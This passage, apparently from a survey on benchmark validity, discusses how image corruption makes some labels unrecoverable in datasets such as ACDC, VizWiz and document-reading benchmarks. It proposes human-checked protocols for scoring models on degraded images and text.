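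Other sensors can still record information that the camera loses. Giving the model all four sensors instead of the camera alone raised PQ from 46.9 to 53.6, and from 39.4 to 49.7 at night. *DGFusion* (2025), which presents a method that uses depth to combine the sensors, breaks down the results for the same two baselines by class. With all four sensors, scores rise from 19.3 to 33.5 for riders and from 14.9 to 28.5 for motorcycles, but stay at about 84 for sky, which reflects no laser pulses.

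Some of this gain does not come from recovering hidden objects, since the extra sensors also added 6.5 points in clear conditions. Lidar also misses objects in fog, where 22% of the labelled objects returned no laser points.

### Should these pixels count?

It seems unfair to penalize a model for mislabelling pixels that no person could identify from the same image. The simple remedy is to exclude them from scoring, as the BRAVO challenge did with pixels behind lens flares and PASCAL VOC does with its "difficult" objects.

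Sakaridis and colleagues reject leaving unreadable pixels out of the score on grounds of safety. On an unlit stretch of road with a pedestrian somewhere in it, one model might confidently label the whole stretch as road while another flags it as unreadable. If the scorer leaves those pixels out, both models get the same score, even though the first may lead the driving system to hit the pedestrian and the second gives it a reason to slow down.

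This is a good argument for UIoU, though the metric only partly reflects it. UIoU gives a lucky guess as much credit as an "invalid" label. It penalises labelling a pedestrian as road no more per pixel than labelling one as building, though the first error is much more dangerous. A pedestrian whom nobody could find in stage 2 has no label, so UIoU does not penalise a model for missing them.

It is not an argument for using ordinary IoU on the same pixels, because ordinary IoU gives no credit for uncertainty. A model therefore scores best by always guessing, which is the behaviour the safety argument is meant to discourage.

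Counting these pixels is easier to defend when a system has more than one photograph to use. When Sakaridis and colleagues let their night-time model use predictions from a daytime image of the same place, its IoU rose from 42.5 to 44.1, and another model's rose from 32.1 to 34.8. It is reasonable to expect a car with a stored map to label a wall hidden in the dark, although the map would not help it detect a pedestrian.

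Recent work on ACDC mostly uses other measures. *ICM* (2026), a method for adapting models from Cityscapes to bad weather, reports ordinary mean IoU and outperforms the methods it is compared with by more than 1.9 points. *Semantic Prism* (2026) does evaluate uncertainty, by measuring how well an uncertainty map identifies a model's errors. The model was trained on Cityscapes and reaches a mean IoU of 46.9% on ACDC's 406 validation photographs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a new way of computing the map raised the score from 0.890 to 0.908. But identifying a model's errors is different from identifying unreadable pixels, since models also make errors on readable pixels, as DeepLabv3+ often does.

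A lead of 1.9 points is smaller than the 3.3 points that DeepLabv3+ lost on invalid pixels. A model could gain such a lead by recognizing more of what is visible or by guessing better at what is hidden. Scoring valid and invalid pixels separately would show the difference, and researchers could do this now on the validation photographs, whose annotations are public.

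## VizWiz: asking people whether a photograph can answer a question

ACDC's annotators could leave a pixel blank when they could not tell what it showed. VizWiz, a visual question answering dataset, gives the people who answer its questions a similar option. Blind people took the photographs to ask about things around them, such as what kind of soup was in a can. They could not check that a picture was sharp or showed the right object, so many of the pictures do not contain the answer.

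The photographs and spoken questions came in through a phone app released in 2011. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, selected 31,173 of the questions and had ten paid online workers answer each one. The workers could give a short answer or one of two refusals:

- "Unsuitable Image", if the image was too poor in quality to answer the question, for example all black or too blurry
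- "Unanswerable", if they could not answer the question from the image for any other reason

People replied "Unsuitable Image" to the question "What type of soup is this?" about one photograph, and "Unanswerable" to "Who is this mail for?" about another. A question counts as unanswerable if at least half of its ten replies are one of these two, and 28.63% of the questions met this rule. *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that 27% of the 20,523 training questions and 32% of the 4,319 validation questions in the current version of VizWiz are unanswerable.

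VizWiz scores a refusal like any other answer, so a model gets credit for refusing when people did. Models trained on VQA 2.0, an older dataset of questions about COCO photographs, scored 6% to 7% on the unanswerable questions. The same models scored about 80% after Gurari and colleagues trained them on VizWiz. A corruption benchmark that keeps the answers given for the clean images would mark such refusals wrong.

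### Recognizable but unanswerable

*Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) tested whether people could tell what VizWiz photographs showed at all. Its dataset, VizWiz-QualityIssues, covers 39,181 photographs, 83% of which came with a question. Five workers either described each photograph in a sentence or clicked a button to say that its content was unrecognizable. They could zoom in on the photograph and rotate it, and they also marked any of six flaws they noticed. A label counts if at least two workers chose it.

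| Flaw | Share of photographs | Share of these that are unrecognizable |
|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | 55.6% | 19% |
| Blur | 41.0% | 26% |
| Needs rotating | 17.5% | 8% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Something in the way | 3.6% | just over 40% |
| No flaws | 48.4% | 4% |

(The 19% and 26% are calculations from other percentages that Chiu and colleagues report.)

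Overall, 14.8% of the photographs were unrecognizable. The share of unanswerable questions was 28.7% for all photographs and 58.7% for unrecognizable ones. Bayes' rule then gives the share of unanswerable questions that come with an unrecognizable photograph:

$$P(\text{unrecognizable}\mid\text{unanswerable})=\frac{0.587\times 0.148}{0.287}=0.303$$

Chiu and colleagues report 30.2%, which matches apart from rounding. So in about 70% of the unanswerable cases, people could recognize what the photograph showed. For every 1,000 questions, the figures work out as follows:

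| | Answerable | Unanswerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizable | 652 | 200 | 852 |
| Unrecognizable | 61 | 87 | 148 |
| Total | 713 | 287 | 1,000 |

Recognizability is therefore a poor test of whether an answer is still valid. With proportions like these, a benchmark maker who kept only the questions whose images were still recognizable would end up with a set in which 23% of the questions were unanswerable, and would discard 61 questions that people could answer.

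A photograph can be recognizable and still not answer a question. It may plainly show a milk carton, but the expiry date may be on the other side or too blurred to read. The blurred date is the same problem as the bus's route number. A photograph may also be a green smear that nobody can describe, yet still answer "What color is this?" The question itself can help people interpret the image. Someone asked about the flavour of a soup knows to look for a can, whereas the workers who described the photographs saw only the image.

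### How the labelling adds to the mismatch

Some of the mismatch comes from the labelling, because different workers did the two tasks under different voting rules. Suppose 40% of people cannot make out a photograph. On average, two of the five describers will click the button, which labels the photograph unrecognizable, and four of the ten answerers will refuse, which leaves its question labelled answerable. The two labels seem to conflict, although the same share of people struggled with the photograph in both tasks.

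Under these rules, a photograph counts as unrecognizable more easily than a question counts as unanswerable. With matching rules, the 61 would probably be smaller and the 200 larger. The low threshold also allows contradictory labels. Bad framing (55.6%) and "no flaws" (48.4%) add up to 104%, so at least 4% of the photographs have both labels.

Gurari and colleagues found that 28% of their images had "Unsuitable Image" replies from at least two of ten workers, nearly twice the share that Chiu and colleagues found unrecognizable, based on two of five workers. The different numbers of workers could explain the whole gap, so it may not mean that poor quality prevents answers much more often than it prevents recognition. If each worker independently had a 10% chance of rejecting an image, 26% of images would get two or more rejections from ten workers, but only 8% would from five. Publishing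 the share of workers who refused would be safer than publishing a yes-or-no label.

### Automatic quality scores

Having a program decide which images are still usable would be much cheaper than asking people. Chiu and colleagues tried five existing measures of image quality on their photographs: BRISQUE, NIQE and three neural networks. Unlike PSNR, these need no clean original for comparison. None could separate recognizable photographs from unrecognizable ones, because the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily.

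Chiu and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that these measures come from work on artificial damage, such as compression and added noise, which looks different from the effects of poor focus, lighting or framing. The other is that overall quality differs from recognizability, since people may still recognize what is in an ugly picture.

The artificial-damage explanation doesn't apply to a corruption benchmark, where the damage is also artificial, so the measures might do better there. The other explanation still applies, and it is more serious for question answering, because a score computed from the image alone is the same whether the question is about the colour of a can or the flavour of the soup.

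A network trained on the workers' own labels did much better at finding unrecognizable photographs, with an average precision of 80%, compared with 17% for random guessing. Predicting answerability is harder and depends partly on the question. Gurari and colleagues got an average precision of 49% from the question alone, 64% from the photograph alone and 72% from both. Chiu and colleagues' best model reached 74%. At its standard setting, it found 82% of the unanswerable questions, but judging by its reported scores, about four in ten of the questions it flagged as unanswerable were answerable. Newer models may do better, but anyone who wants to use one as a filter would first need to test it against human judgements.

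### Why people give different answers

Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, tested how often poor images cause people to answer the same visual question differently. They took 29,921 questions from VizWiz and 15,034 from VQA 2.0, each with ten answers that were not all identical. Five workers saw each question with its photograph and answers, and picked from a list of nine reasons all those that explained why the answers differed.

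Low image quality contributed to the disagreement in 23.8% of the VizWiz questions and 2.6% of the VQA 2.0 questions, counting reasons that at least two workers picked. Other reasons were much more common across both datasets: 81.3% of the questions were ambiguous, 72.9% had answers at different levels of detail (such as "plane" and "Boeing"), and 68.3% had synonyms. Careless answers were a factor in about 1%.

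Disagreement is therefore weak evidence that an image has lost information. An increase in disagreement after corruption is better evidence, because ambiguous wording and synonyms cause disagreement on the clean image too. Asking people which part of the image they are answering about can also help, since different answers may refer to different objects. *VQA Therapy* (2023) collects this information for both datasets.

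Workers often picked "low quality image" together with "answer not present", although "answer not present" is defined only for good images. Perhaps they couldn't tell whether blur had hidden the answer or the photograph had never included it. A clean version of the same photograph would show which was true.

### Vision-language models on photographs people can read

VizWiz photographs can also reveal model fragility, if researchers first establish that people can get the answer. In *"It's trained by non-disabled people"*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,859 photographs of household products. Researchers identified the product, brand and variety in each one, a colleague checked the result, and they dropped any photograph they remained unsure about. They then checked whether captions from four vision-language models had these details right:

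| Flaws in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
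| All flawed photographs | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

People had identified every one of these products, so the errors on flawed photographs are mostly due to the models. Rotation is the clearest case because turning a photograph on its side removes no information, yet Molmo identified only about a third of the rotated products.

The comparison is imperfect because the flawed and flawless photographs show different products, some of which may be harder to name than others. The researchers could also look up product pictures online when they were unsure, so they sometimes had more evidence than the models. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

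The result also applies only to the details the researchers checked. Blind people surveyed for the study wanted to know expiry dates and ingredients too, but Garg and colleagues could not label these reliably from the photographs. They cite earlier work in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages were legible. A model may name a medicine correctly from a photograph in which the dose is illegible.

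Newer models often refuse to answer questions about poor photographs, but the refusal rate varies widely between models. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 150 VizWiz photographs that at least four of five workers had called low quality. Gemma 4 12B refused to answer for 71% of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 51% and InternVL3.5-8B for 8%. None of the three refused for more than 3% of the 150 clean photographs. A higher refusal rate isn't necessarily better, because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs for low quality rather than unanswerability. The prompt also matters. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) found that models identify far more unanswerable questions when asked directly whether a question is answerable.

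### A protocol for corrupted images

VizWiz's two refusals and ACDC's two-stage labelling can be combined to check the inherited answers of a corruption benchmark:

1. A worker sees the corrupted image and the question, but not the inherited answer. As in VizWiz-QualityIssues, the worker can zoom in and rotate the image.
2. The worker gives an answer or chooses one of two refusals: the image is too poor, or the answer isn't in the picture.
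3. The worker can no longer change this reply. They now see the clean image and answer again.
4. Ten workers do this for each corrupted image. Nobody sees the same photograph again at another severity.
5. Researchers merge synonyms and compare the two sets of replies.

Using the same workers for both images removes some irrelevant differences. For example, a worker who doesn't know dog breeds will fail on the clean image too, so the corruption doesn't get the blame. For the bus's route number, the replies might look like this:

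| Most replies, corrupted image | Most replies, clean image | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "38" | "38" | Keep the inherited answer |
| "The image is too poor" | "38" | Accept a refusal as correct |
| Different numbers | "38" | Accept a refusal, as people are probably guessing |
| "33" | "38" | Review or remove the question, as the image misleads people |
| Anything | "The answer isn't in the picture" | Remove the question, as it never had an answer |

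Ten replies give only a rough estimate. If exactly half of all people could read the number, the share who could read it in a sample of ten would typically be off by about 16 percentage points. Borderline images will therefore often be misjudged, but averages over a hundred images are much more reliable.

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a diary study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. Here too, researchers first decided whether each of 626 follow-up questions was answerable from the photograph, and rejected cases such as very blurry pictures and extreme close-ups. Of the answerable questions, the app answered 22.2% incorrectly and declined to answer 10.8%.

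### Guessing, cost and missing originals

People can answer a question about a photograph correctly even when the photograph doesn't show the answer. If a stop sign is too blurred to show any colour, most people will still say that it is red. VizWiz's instructions encouraged such guesses. Workers who didn't know an answer were asked to "provide your best guess", and if they had to speculate, they were asked to choose an answer most people would agree on. Guessing is reasonable when the goal is to help a blind person, but it overstates what the image shows. Workers also had to say whether they thought they had answered correctly (no, maybe or yes), which could help identify guesses.

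In a corruption benchmark, workers should answer only from what they can see. A separate group can answer the same questions with no image, to measure how far common sense gets them. Let *h* be the share of people who answer correctly from the corrupted image, and *g* the share who do so with no image. If everyone who cannot see the answer guesses, the share who can see it is

$$s=\frac{h-g}{1-g}$$

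For a yes-or-no question with *h* = 70% and *g* = 50%, *s* is 40%. If some people refuse instead of guessing, the true share is higher, up to 70%. But the corrupted image may still show a kitchen or a street, which helps people guess and makes *s* too high.

Cost limits how many images people can check. Chiu and colleagues paid 13.2 cents per worker for each photograph, which took 47 seconds on average. At those rates, collecting ten replies for each of 100 questions in all 75 combinations of corruption and severity would cost $9,900 and take about 980 hours. Also asking about the clean images could double both figures. Using only five corruptions at three severities would require a fifth of the money and time. Expert labelling is even slower. Four researchers spent more than three months on the low-quality product photographs in Garg and colleagues' study.

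The rates from VizWiz don't carry over to corrupted benchmarks. Bad framing is the most common flaw in its photographs, and some of the 28% of questions that people could not answer are about things outside the picture. Corruptions such as blur, noise and fog don't cause this problem because they leave the framing unchanged.

VizWiz also has no clean versions of its poor photographs. If ten people refuse to answer a question about a blurry one, nobody can check what the right answer was or whether a sharp picture from the same position would have shown it. Synthetic corruption solves this problem, and Wang and colleagues applied seven kinds of image edits to their clean VizWiz photographs. However, they chose the strengths by looking through batches of images, and they state that "no human validity rate was measured" for the edited photographs.

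Even if everyone asked says that a question cannot be answered from the photograph, this shows only that people cannot see the answer. Before releasing VizWiz, Gurari and colleagues removed 578 poor-quality images because they suspected that image processing could reveal personal information in them. A model might likewise recover a detail that people cannot see, as it might from the dark photographs in MUSES.

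## Scene text and documents that may no longer be legible

Many of the questions blind people asked in VizWiz require reading text, such as a product's expiry date or the dose of a medicine. Reading depends on some of the smallest marks in an image, and a single wrong character can make the answer wrong. Legibility is also easy to check, because people can type what they read and a program can compare it with the original text.

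### How tall the letters are

Type sizes are in points, with 72 points to the inch. A lower-case x is roughly half as tall as the nominal type size, so for type of *p* points scanned at *d* dots per inch (dpi), its height in pixels is about

$$h\approx 0.48\times\frac{p}{72}\times d$$

The factor varies by font. The value 0.48 fits a rule of thumb from the documentation of Tesseract, a program for optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into characters. EasyRPA's *Evaluating and Enhancing Image Quality for OCR* quotes the rule that 10-point type at 300 dpi typically has an x-height of about 20 pixels. At 150 dpi the x-height is about 10 pixels, and fourfold downscaling reduces it to 2.5 pixels, the height of the shrunken route number on the bus.

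One page usually contains several sizes of type. At 150 dpi, the x-heights in pixels are:

| Type on the page | Full size | Downscaled twofold | Downscaled fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-point title | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 10-point body text | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6-point footnote | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

After fourfold downscaling, people could probably still read the title but not the rest, so only questions about the title would keep their answers.

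Dots per inch (dpi) alone is a poor measure of legibility. iDigBio's *Resolution Requirements*, a guide to photographing text, notes that 16-point type at 200 dpi gives better OCR results than 8-point type at 300 dpi. This is consistent with the formula, which gives an x-height of 21 pixels for the first and 16 for the second. Willus Dotkom (2018), in *Optimal image resolution (dpi/ppi) for Tesseract 4.0.0 and eng.traineddata?*, ran Tesseract on over 2 million letters in six fonts and three type sizes. The error rate depended most on the height of a capital letter in pixels, whatever the dpi or point size.

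Tesseract's documentation warns that accuracy drops once letters are smaller than 10-point type at 300 dpi, but people and newer models can read text with far fewer pixels per letter. Ohnishi and Oda's readers improved little beyond 12 samples per letter. *Hawkeye* (2026), which trains vision-language models to read blurry text, found that most current models read at least 90% of characters correctly in clean digital text about 5 pixels tall. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra's character accuracy was only 27%, but the small Hawkeye 4B model reached 48%, so some of the text that GPT-6 Astra misread must have been readable.

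In real photographs, the same models began to make more errors when the mean text height fell to about 20 pixels, four times the limit for clean text. Blur, uneven light and slanted lettering are likely reasons. A minimum height measured on clean text is therefore too low for photographs, while one measured on photographs would reject a lot of readable clean text.

### Strokes, gaps and contrast

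Readers tell letters apart by their strokes and the gaps between them. Take a lower-case n with an x-height of 10 pixels, whose two upright strokes are 2 pixels wide and 4 pixels apart. Gaussian blur spreads the ink sideways into the gap. Ignoring the arch at the top, the darkness at the middle of a stroke and at the middle of the gap would be:

| Blur (σ, in pixels) | Stroke | Gap |
|---|---|---|
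| None | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 68% | 5% |
| 2 | 39% | 27% |
| 3 | 30% | 32% |

At a blur of σ = 3, the gap between the strokes is darker than the strokes themselves, so the letter is a smudge that could equally be an o or an a. If the letter were twice as large, the same blur would have the effect that σ = 1.5 has here, and the strokes would stay distinct. A fixed blur setting will therefore make some documents illegible and barely affect others.

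Blur does more harm to faint text. At σ = 2, the strokes are darker than the gap between them by 12% of the original contrast. For black ink on white paper, that difference is about 30 grey levels, which is easy to see. For pencil only 40 levels darker than the paper, it is about 5 levels, and moderate noise would hide it.

JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so its effect on text depends on how many letters share a block. A 10-pixel letter spans more than one block, but at an x-height of 2.5 pixels, one block can contain parts of three letters. Heavy compression may keep only a few coarse patterns of light and dark in that block. Shrinking a page before compressing it can therefore destroy text that would have remained legible if compressed at full size.

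Shrinking an image can make even large text illegible if thin lines define the text's shape. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tested this with 300 images that each contain two texts, one drawn in contours and the other in shading. Ten people typed what they could read, with two people per image. At 512 × 512 pixels, they read 99.7% of the contour texts and 96.3% of the shading texts. At 64 × 64 pixels, they read none of the contour texts but 98.7% of the shading texts.

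This study is one of the few that test how well people read the same images at two resolutions. The images were designed to have this property, so ordinary signs and documents will rarely show such a clear split.

### When the model shrinks the image itself

When a benchmark downscales its images, the files it supplies lose detail that no model can recover. Many evaluations also shrink images before passing them to the model, and many models shrink them again internally. Text lost in these later steps is still in the supplied file, so a resulting wrong answer is not due to information loss from the corruption.

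A page 11 inches tall, scanned at 300 dpi, is 3,300 pixels tall, and its 10-point type has an x-height of 20 pixels. Limiting the longest side would change the x-height as follows:

| Longest side allowed | x-height |
|---|---|
| No limit | 20 pixels |
| 2,048 pixels | 12 pixels |
| 1,024 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 512 pixels | 3 pixels |

Downscaling harms text more in photographs because the page rarely fills the frame. If the same page takes up half the height of a photograph 4,096 pixels tall, its x-height is 12 pixels in the original file and 6 pixels after the photograph is downscaled to a 2,048-pixel limit.

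*DocIntent* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) capped the longest side of every document photograph at 2,048 pixels before giving it to a model, to stay within limits on upload size and memory. This is a reasonable precaution, but a person checking the original file could read small print that was missing from the model's copy.

Resizing can also make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a model reduces every image to 1,024 pixels. If a benchmark halves a page from 2,048 pixels to 1,024, the model's input and score barely change, because shrinking the clean image had already made the small print unreadable.

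An evaluator can test for this problem simply by cropping the region around the answer at full resolution, keeping the crop small enough to avoid downscaling, and asking the question again. If the model now reads the text, the earlier error came from resizing or from failing to find the right place on the page. If it still fails, the evaluator should have people read the same crop before attributing the error to the corruption.

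### Words can be guessed, serial numbers cannot

Readers don't need every letter to recognize a word. If only "beau" and "ful" are legible in "beautiful", there is just one likely completion. A smudged digit in a serial number leaves ten possibilities, and two leave a hundred. Even mild damage adds up over a long number. A reader who gets each digit right 90% of the time, independently, reads an entire eight-digit number correctly only 43% of the time.

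Completing a word from partial evidence is a normal part of reading, and a benchmark can reasonably accept it. But a model may also complete names, amounts and codes this way, and a plausible completion of these is often wrong.

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested whether models read printed text or guess it from knowledge of the language. They altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text so that guessing would produce errors. The output of all five vision-language models they tested moved further from the displayed text than that of two traditional OCR systems. Applying the same test to a corrupted benchmark would show which correct answers came from the image and which from familiarity with the language.

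People also guess words instead of reading them, though apparently less than models do. *WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and people on 500 difficult handwritten documents. People scored 77.1% and the best model scored 71.9%. Expecting certain words instead of reading what was there caused between 63% and 91% of the models' errors and 49% of people's errors. The human score may mean that some of the writing is illegible to anyone, but the task includes transcribing tables and formulas, which people can get wrong even when they can read every character.

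The scoring rule matters as well. Many document benchmarks use average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), which is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's answer *a* into the reference answer *b*:

$$s(a,b)=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{\text{edits}}{\max(|a|,|b|)} & \text{if the fraction is below }0.5\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Edit-distance metrics such as ANLS give partial credit so that small reading errors are not punished too heavily. If the reference answer is the ZIP code "80202" and a model guesses a blurred digit and answers "80262", it gets 80% credit, even though mail sent to that code would go to the wrong place. A model that says the code is illegible gets no credit. When a question depends on an exact number, exact-match accuracy is the better measure, with a separate score for refusals.

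### How four datasets handle the original text

Several recent datasets degrade documents on purpose, but they differ in whether they treat the original text as the right output. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustVisRAG*, keep every answer unchanged. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, change the expected output where characters are unreadable. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *WildDoc*, retake any photograph that no longer contains the answer. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WeVisDoc*, build a training dataset and reject or crop pages that have lost text.

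| Dataset | Made by | Degradation | Who or what checks legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion-VisRAG | Chen and colleagues | 12 synthetic types, 5 photographed | No check described in the main text |
| KIE-HVQA | He and colleagues | Blur and obstruction on the answer's characters | Vision-language models |
| WildDoc | Wang and colleagues | Four photographs of each document | Human inspectors, plus a reading test |
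| WeVisDoc training data | Yu and colleagues | Simulated printing, scanning and photography | A rule that all text must stay readable |

#### Distortion-VisRAG: the answers stay the same

Distortion-VisRAG is by far the largest of these benchmarks, with 367,608 pairs of questions and documents. It tests systems that search a collection of page images and then answer a question from what they find. For the synthetic part, Chen and colleagues gave each page one of 12 degradations at one of five severities, both chosen at random, and left the questions and answers unchanged. The pages come from existing datasets of reports, slides, infographics, scientific papers and charts.

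The accuracy scores below are for questions where the system receives the correct page, so search errors play no part:

| System | Clean pages | Synthetic degradation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the image | 63.5 | 54.5 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o, given text from an OCR program | 53.1 | 37.9 | 15.2 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 63.4 | 51.5 | 11.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 with RobustVisRAG training | 67.3 | 57.9 | 9.5 |

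Degrading the pages lowered GPT-4o's score by 6 points more when it relied on the OCR program than when it read the images itself. The degraded pages were the same in both cases, so some of the text that the OCR program lost must still have been readable. RobustVisRAG training raised MiniCPM's score by 6.4 points on degraded pages and 4 points on clean pages, so it reduced the gap between them by only 2.4 points.

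The two best systems still lose about 9 points, and it is unclear from the benchmark how much of that loss any reader could avoid. Random severities make this harder to judge, because a slightly darkened slide counts as much as a dense report with severely reduced resolution.

The same assumption affects training. RobustVisRAG trains a model to bring its internal features for a degraded page closer to its features for the clean page. Where the damage has erased a number, this encourages the model to guess the number. Training on Foggy Cityscapes with clean labels may also encourage guessing.

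Chen and colleagues printed pages and photographed them with blur, low light, low resolution, shadow or paper damage. The photographed part has 1,891 questions, which are different from those in the clean test, so the difference between the two sets of scores doesn't isolate the effect of the corruptions.

#### KIE-HVQA: unreadable characters become blanks

He and colleagues built KIE-HVQA from receipts, identity cards and other documents, with 400 test items. A program locates each character of the answer, and another blurs or covers some of them at random. Each character then gets one of three labels:

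- Legible: the model should output it
- Partly obscured but still recognizable to people: the model should output it too
- Unrecognizable: the model should leave a blank

They describe the labels as pixel-level annotations, but the score compares characters. In their example, the word "Beautiful" has its first "e" partly covered and its "t" and "i" completely hidden, so the right output is "Beau", two blanks and "ful". A model that writes "Beautiful" differs from this in two of nine places, so its similarity is 78%, compared with 100% for a model that leaves the blanks.

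Guessing hidden letters correctly therefore scores lower than reporting that they are hidden, whereas ACDC's uncertainty-aware score gives both the same credit. Penalizing correct guesses is clearly right for the number on an identity card, but it seems too strict for "Beautiful", which any fluent reader would complete correctly. A fairer rule might allow completions of ordinary words but require blanks in names, dates and numbers.

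He et al. also used this scheme to train a model. The reward combines the similarity for clear characters, unclear characters and the final answer. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.1% on average, compared with 30.2% for GPT-4o and 35.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the trained model's lead over GPT-4o probably comes from knowing the output format. GPT-4o scored only 22.8% on the characters labelled clear and 36.1% on the unclear ones, although clear characters should be easier to read. The two models are much closer on ordinary tests of extracting information from documents, where GPT-4o scored 163 points and the trained model 183. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that training can teach a model to leave blanks than that GPT-4o reads badly.

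The visibility labels are another weak point. He and colleagues cut each degraded character out of the image and asked several models, including GPT and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whether it was visible. But the middle label is defined by what people can recognize, and although they list manual verification as a stage of their work, the visibility check they describe relies on models.

Models are a risky substitute for people in judging whether text is legible. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) cut up and overlapped written text in ways that people could still read easily, but leading vision-language models often produced unrelated or incoherent output. A model may therefore label a character as unrecognizable when most people would read it without trouble. It may also label text as legible when people can't read it, since *Hawkeye*'s models read some text only 4 pixels tall.

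#### WildDoc: retaking unreadable photographs

WildDoc reuses questions from three datasets, including DocVQA, a set of 50,000 questions about scanned business documents. To build DocVQA, Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020) had one group of workers write questions with answers copied exactly from the page, and another group answer them without seeing those answers. The researchers reviewed the questions on which the two groups disagreed, and they limited the number of poor black-and-white scans. These steps make the answers for the clean images about as reliable as such labels get.

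Wang and colleagues printed the documents and photographed each one four times, varying the light, angle, creases, shadows and blur, for a total of over 12,000 images. Inspectors first checked that each photograph followed its instructions and showed the whole document. They then compared it with its questions and answers, and asked for a new photograph if they could not read the answers from it.

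Inspectors who know the answer may find it in a photograph that would defeat anyone else. But Wang and colleagues also ran a proper reading test with 1,000 of the DocVQA questions. People answered 97.2% correctly from the photographs, against 98.1% for the original scans. Models did much worse. The table gives ANLS for the DocVQA part, and the share of questions that each model answered correctly from all four photographs:

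| Model | Original scans | Photographs | Right on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 54.3 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 63.2 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.5 | 80.3 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.4 | 81.0 | 68.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the drops come from the models' limitations, not from lost information. This is convincing for these models, because the human loss of 0.9 points is only about 3% of GPT-4o's 28-point drop. Even if sampling error hid a human loss of 2 points, that loss would explain very little of the drop.

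WildDoc's human score of 98.1% on the original scans may come from an older paper rather than from the same people answering the same 1,000 questions. Mathew and colleagues reported a human ANLS of 0.981 on DocVQA, which is the same number, and an exact-match accuracy of 94.4%. If WildDoc reused that ANLS score, the small human gap between scans and photographs would be less exact than it looks, but the 97.2% on photographs would still show that nearly all of the answers were readable.

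A few bad labels matter more when testing newer models, which lose fewer points on the photographs. Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 95.6 on the clean DocVQA test set and 92.8 on the photographs. If the human loss of 0.9 points is right, unreadable text could account for up to a third of this 2.8-point fall, but only a small part of the 28 points that earlier models lost.

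The reading test also covered only the DocVQA questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell most on chart questions, from 86.7% to 30.3%, but Wang and colleagues do not report how accurately people answered those questions from the photographs.

Other datasets also include photographed documents. *MDPBench* (2026) bends or wrinkles printed pages and photographs each document three times, twice indoors and once outdoors. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) recaptures a whole document benchmark in five ways, including flat scans, warped pages and photographs of screens. Specialized models read characters on the flat scans nearly as accurately as in the original digital files. This is good evidence that printing and scanning left the text intact, because a model could not transcribe a full page so accurately without legible text. A failure on a warped page or a screen photograph would be harder to interpret.

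#### WeVisDoc: matching the damage to the text

WeVisDoc trains models to turn a page image into structured text. To avoid teaching a model to guess at illegible text, Yu and colleagues keep the original text for a degraded page only "while all supervised content remains visible and readable". If some of that content is lost, they either discard the page or cut out a readable part and use only the text in that part.

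Before degrading a page, they also limit how severe the degradation may be, based on the size of the symbols, the thickness of formula strokes and table lines, and the density of the text. This is much better than using the same five severities for everything.

In a second stage, they look for pages on which the model still makes many errors, to train on them more. They first check whether each page's reference text is wrong or the page is unreadable because of cropping, blur, obstruction or low resolution. They exclude unreadable pages from this extra training but may keep them for robustness tests. The second stage raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on real degraded pages by 4 points, but it combined several changes, so the gain can't be credited to the legibility check.

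Yu and colleagues give no numerical threshold for "readable" and do not say whether people or programs apply the rule to each page. People can't have examined all of the about 40 million training records. The principle would work well for a benchmark, which is small enough for people to check.

### Models that decide whether they can read

A model could also judge for itself whether an image is good enough. DocIntent, the method from Huang and colleagues, uses such judgements to decide when to repair a document photograph:

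1. The model looks at the photograph and the question and decides whether it can answer. If so, it answers.
2. If not, it names the flaw that gets in the way most, such as blur, shadow or a curved page, and runs a repair tool for that flaw.
3. It compares the versions before and after. If the relevant text has become harder to read, it undoes the repair and stops using that tool.
4. It returns to the first step with the better version.

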